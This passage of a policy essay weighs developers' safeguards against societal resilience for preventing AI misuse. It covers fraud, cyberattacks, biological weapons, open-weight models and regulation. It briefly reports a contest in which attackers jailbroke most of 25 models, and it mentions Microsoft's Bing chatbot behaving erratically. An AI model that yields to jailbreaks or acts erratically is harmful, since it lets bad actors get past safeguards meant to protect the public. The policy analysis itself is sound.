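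AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) is more optimistic, arguing that companies can make closed models "meaningfully secure" through careful engineering and monitoring. It cites Anthropic's classifiers and a 2024 contest in which participants attacked 25 models without knowing which was which. Only two models resisted significantly, and both were prototypes from Gray Swan, which ran the contest. The article discloses that one of its authors co-founded Gray Swan and that the founder of the organisation that funds AI Frontiers helped invent one of the prototypes' defences. FAR.AI's later tests support the claim better, because FAR.AI is a nonprofit that was comparing different companies' models.

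#### One success may be too many

A control that stops 90% of frauds prevents roughly 90% of the losses, and the remaining frauds are bearable. A single engineered epidemic could be catastrophic, so the important figure is the chance that nobody ever succeeds. With 100 independent attempts, each with a 1% chance of getting past every defence, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. Halving the chance for each attempt reduces this to about 39%. A developer can therefore do a lot of good by halving each attempt's chance of success, even if determined people still get past its safeguards.

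This is a strong argument for good safeguards, but it doesn't show that they should come first, because better DNA screening could also halve the chance of success. The model is an early barrier in a biological project, though developers-first writers sometimes treat it as the last. The user still has to obtain materials, make the work succeed in a laboratory and release the result. The model is much closer to being the last barrier in hacking, where an AI agent can carry out the attack itself against an unpatched system.

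#### What open weights do to the argument

The first two premises hold only for models that a company hosts. AI Frontiers acknowledges that one unsafe open model could enable widespread harm and that open alternatives may make the security of closed models moot. It adds that developers have less reason to make their own open models safe if an unsafe one is already available.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from the same fact and conclude that society should prepare for wide access. AI Frontiers asks policymakers to weigh open access against safety but doesn't propose a particular rule. The main question is whether anyone could limit open releases for long enough to matter without giving up too much. The answer depends on foreign governments, the cost of training and the benefits of open models, so evidence about jailbreaks can't settle it. For example, someone could think Fable 5's safeguards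 are excellent and still doubt that Zhipu will stop publishing weights.

Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if developers train models to be useless at finding software flaws, defenders will lose the tool while determined attackers build their own. Developers can answer that vetted access lets defenders keep the tool, though so far most defenders don't have that access.

#### Who should pay

Who should prevent misuse and who should pay for prevention are separate questions. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a common legal principle that gives responsibility to whoever can avoid the harm at the lowest cost. An email provider may be able to stop phishing at the lowest cost, but it didn't create the extra phishing and earns nothing from the model. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that defences outside the model place a great burden on the rest of society. For example, because any video could now be fake, everyone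 has to find new ways to judge whether one is real.

They think developers have a moral duty to bear some of these costs, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but see no legal way to enforce it. This is a gap in the society-first view, because without enforcement, placing the main defences downstream also leaves most of the costs there.

### Shared layers

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest account of the shared-layers view. More than 100 experts contributed to it, with advice from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The report argues that technical safeguards reduce misuse but sometimes fail, that some risks arise only when AI interacts with the institutions around it, and that a society relying on one measure is exposed when that measure fails. It therefore treats resilience as a further layer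 to complement the developer's safeguards.

The report sorts these outside measures by what they do about a shock. Some resist it, as when a DNA supplier refuses an order or a company requires a second proof of identity at login. Others absorb it, for instance by cutting infected computers off from the rest of a network. Backups kept offline help an organisation recover without paying a ransom. Adaptation measures, such as better incident reporting, make the next shock less damaging. One measure can serve several of these purposes.

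Kapoor was one of the report's writers and Narayanan a senior adviser. They may not agree with everything in it, but their own essays are compatible with most of it. In those essays, they say that refusal training hinders casual misusers and that testing models has some use. The other advocates of resilience also present it as an addition to other measures. Bernardi and colleagues call adaptation a complement to changing what models can do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), which discusses open-weight models, recommends that preparation "reinforce, not replace" the governance of developers.

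Specialists have given resilience more attention as misuse has grown. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made it a fourth area of research, on the grounds that prevention alone had proved insufficient. It cites a steep rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and sexual abuse imagery, and the role of open-weight models in many incidents. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) adds that people can become more dangerous without a better model, for instance by combining an existing one with sensitive biological data. Safeguards on new models may not catch this, but controls on the physical supply chain still can.

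The shared-layers view is easy to agree with but hard to act on. A minister with one budget probably already knows that both sides matter. Bengio and colleagues deliberately make no policy recommendations, and they describe current efforts at resilience as "largely untested", with little concrete evidence that most of the measures work against AI-related harm. Their preference for layers is sensible, since no one knows which layer will fail, but no one has measured how much protection the layers give together.

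*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* offers something closer to a rule for open-weight models. Society's exposure depends on the model's capabilities, who might misuse it and how it is deployed, while resilience determines how much exposure society can safely absorb. Whether a release lowers or raises net risk depends on whether defences improve and spread faster than capable models reach attackers, which is the same race as in Toner's argument. A government could use the rule to decide what to measure but would still have to obtain the measurements.

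Combining a developer's safeguards with outside controls is useful because the two are less likely to fail at the same time. Text filters on the same service tend to fail together, but a DNA supplier looks at the sequence and the customer, neither of which depends on how somebody phrased a question to a chatbot. A moderately good outside control can therefore add more protection than another good filter inside the service.

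### Fraud, cyberattacks and biological weapons

How well each position holds up depends on the harm:

| | Fraud | Cyberattack | Biological weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the developer can recognise | Little in one conversation, more across an account | Ransomware, but not whether a security test has permission | Some specialised requests, among many ordinary questions about biology |
| Who else can intervene | Email providers, banks, app stores | Software maintainers, owners of networks | DNA suppliers, laboratories, health services |
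| Result of one success | Usually a limited loss | A limited loss, or a hospital or power grid out of action | Possibly an epidemic |

The argument that society should carry the main weight is most convincing for fraud. Scammers ask for ordinary text, so refusing to write it would annoy millions of people, and the victim's bank can ask questions that a developer can't. The developer still has one advantage, which is that it can see activity across apps. The studio behind the fake dating profiles spread its work over more than 20 apps, and Anthropic could see much of it together. This supports reviewing accounts and sharing the findings, but stricter refusals would help very little.

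Kapoor and Narayanan base their argument about hacking on the history of fuzzers, programs that search for flaws by feeding software huge numbers of unusual inputs. Security researchers have long had these tools, which find far more flaws than a person could. Anyone can download them, but they have helped defenders more than attackers, because defenders have deeper access to their own systems and paid for much of the development. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest that language models may also help defenders more, even without restrictions on their release.

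The precedent is useful but incomplete. After a fuzzer finds a flaw, the attacker must still write the exploit, break in and find something worth stealing, whereas an AI agent can now do much of that work. Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that earlier transitions caused harm. When malware first spread through the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites, and schools, hospitals and small government agencies are still poorly defended. Developers' safeguards can give defenders time until open-weight models catch up, but after that most of the protection has to come from repairing flaws.

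Biology is the hardest case for a single answer. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2024 that the information was already on the internet and that the difficult parts were obtaining materials, growing cells and spreading the weapon. They added that a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be sure of never helping a terrorist. In the later trial with novices, mid-2025 models gave at most a modest advantage, which fits the first claim. But the second claim sets too high a standard by requiring certainty. A developer can make a project harder by refusing only the most specialised requests, and the harm at stake may justify many mistaken refusals.

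The purchase of DNA is also a better point to intervene than any available against fraud, because refusing an order stops the work whatever advice the buyer has had. But most suppliers failed the test in 2023, and a trained biologist may gain more from current models than the novices did. Neither developers nor suppliers have a good enough record to be relied on alone. The catastrophe argument is therefore a reason to strengthen both, starting with whichever an attacker could currently get past more easily.

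### Whether trust in one side weakens the other

Some people worry that good safeguards could do harm by making people complacent. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the false sense of security problem and describe three ways it could happen. A company or regulator may think a model is safer than it is because nobody has yet found the jailbreak that defeats its safeguards. People may conclude that AI is generally safe because current methods work on today's models, even though those methods will fail on later models. Companies may also do safety work mainly for show, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge the remaining risk.

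Their most striking example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved erratically in public in early 2023. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have prevented this with existing methods, but that the world may be better off because it didn't. The episode did little damage and made many people aware of the problem. They acknowledge that this is speculation about what would otherwise have happened.

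The opposite worry is that talk of resilience will give developers an excuse to be careless. If society is going to prepare for misuse anyway, a company might see less reason to delay a release. *Beyond the Binary* anticipates a related complaint and argues that preparing for misuse is not an admission of failure. It also calls for sustained governance of developers alongside that preparation.

There is little evidence for either worry. Guest and colleagues give reasons and examples but no measurements, and Bengio and colleagues report that there is little evidence on how safeguards and outside measures perform in practice. A researcher could test the first worry by checking whether hospitals or DNA suppliers spend less on security after news of better AI safeguards, and the second by checking whether developers shorten their safety testing when governments fund more outside defences. These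 effects would be hard to separate from other changes in a fast-moving industry.

It is at least possible to calculate how large the effect would have to be. Suppose that half of attempts get past the safeguards and 40% of those get past society's controls:

0.5 × 0.4 = 20% succeed

If better safeguards let through 25% instead of 50%, complacency would have to raise society's failure rate from 40% to 80% to cancel the gain. If they let through 45%, a rise to about 44% would be enough. A company that advertises a slight improvement as a solution could therefore do net harm, which is a reason to publish test results along with their limits, but not to leave a safeguard out.

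The few examples are mixed. Anthropic built strong safeguards for Fable 5 and ran Project Glasswing in the same year, so working on one didn't stop it from working on the other. However, officials treated the failure of one safeguard as a national emergency, which suggests that they relied heavily on it, or at least had little confidence in the other defenses.

### How rules divide the duty

The laws and agreements specific to advanced AI place most of their duties on developers. The EU AI Act sets transparency, copyright and safety requirements for general-purpose models, and a 2025 code of practice helps companies comply. Bengio and colleagues explain that, for the most advanced models, the code covers evaluating and reducing risks, information security and reporting serious incidents. California's SB 53 is narrower. It requires transparency about incidents and about safety frameworks,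 which are developers' own plans for managing risks as models improve.

A law like California's gives outsiders more information but lets the company set many of its own limits. Bengio and colleagues note that most frameworks have no explicit numerical limits on risk, that nobody audits them to a common standard, and that companies have kept earlier voluntary promises unevenly. The frameworks also focus on a few severe dangers, such as biological weapons and hacking, and give less attention to fake intimate images. It is too early to judge whether the laws have reduced harm. New York's RAISE Act, another state law on advanced models, takes effect only in January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

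The US federal government has relied more on cooperation. In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan discussed a rumoured executive order on voluntary testing before release. They considered it a relatively mild measure that could give defenders more time if officials carried it out well. An order followed on 2 June, and Anthropic later cited it when promising the government earlier access to its models. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September is also voluntary. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, so the checking begins with arrangements they make themselves.

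Separate rules impose duties on everyone other than model developers. For example, the American policy on buying synthetic DNA carries penalties but doesn't cover private buyers. An attacker can therefore look for a model whose developer has promised little and a DNA supplier whose customers have no federal grants.
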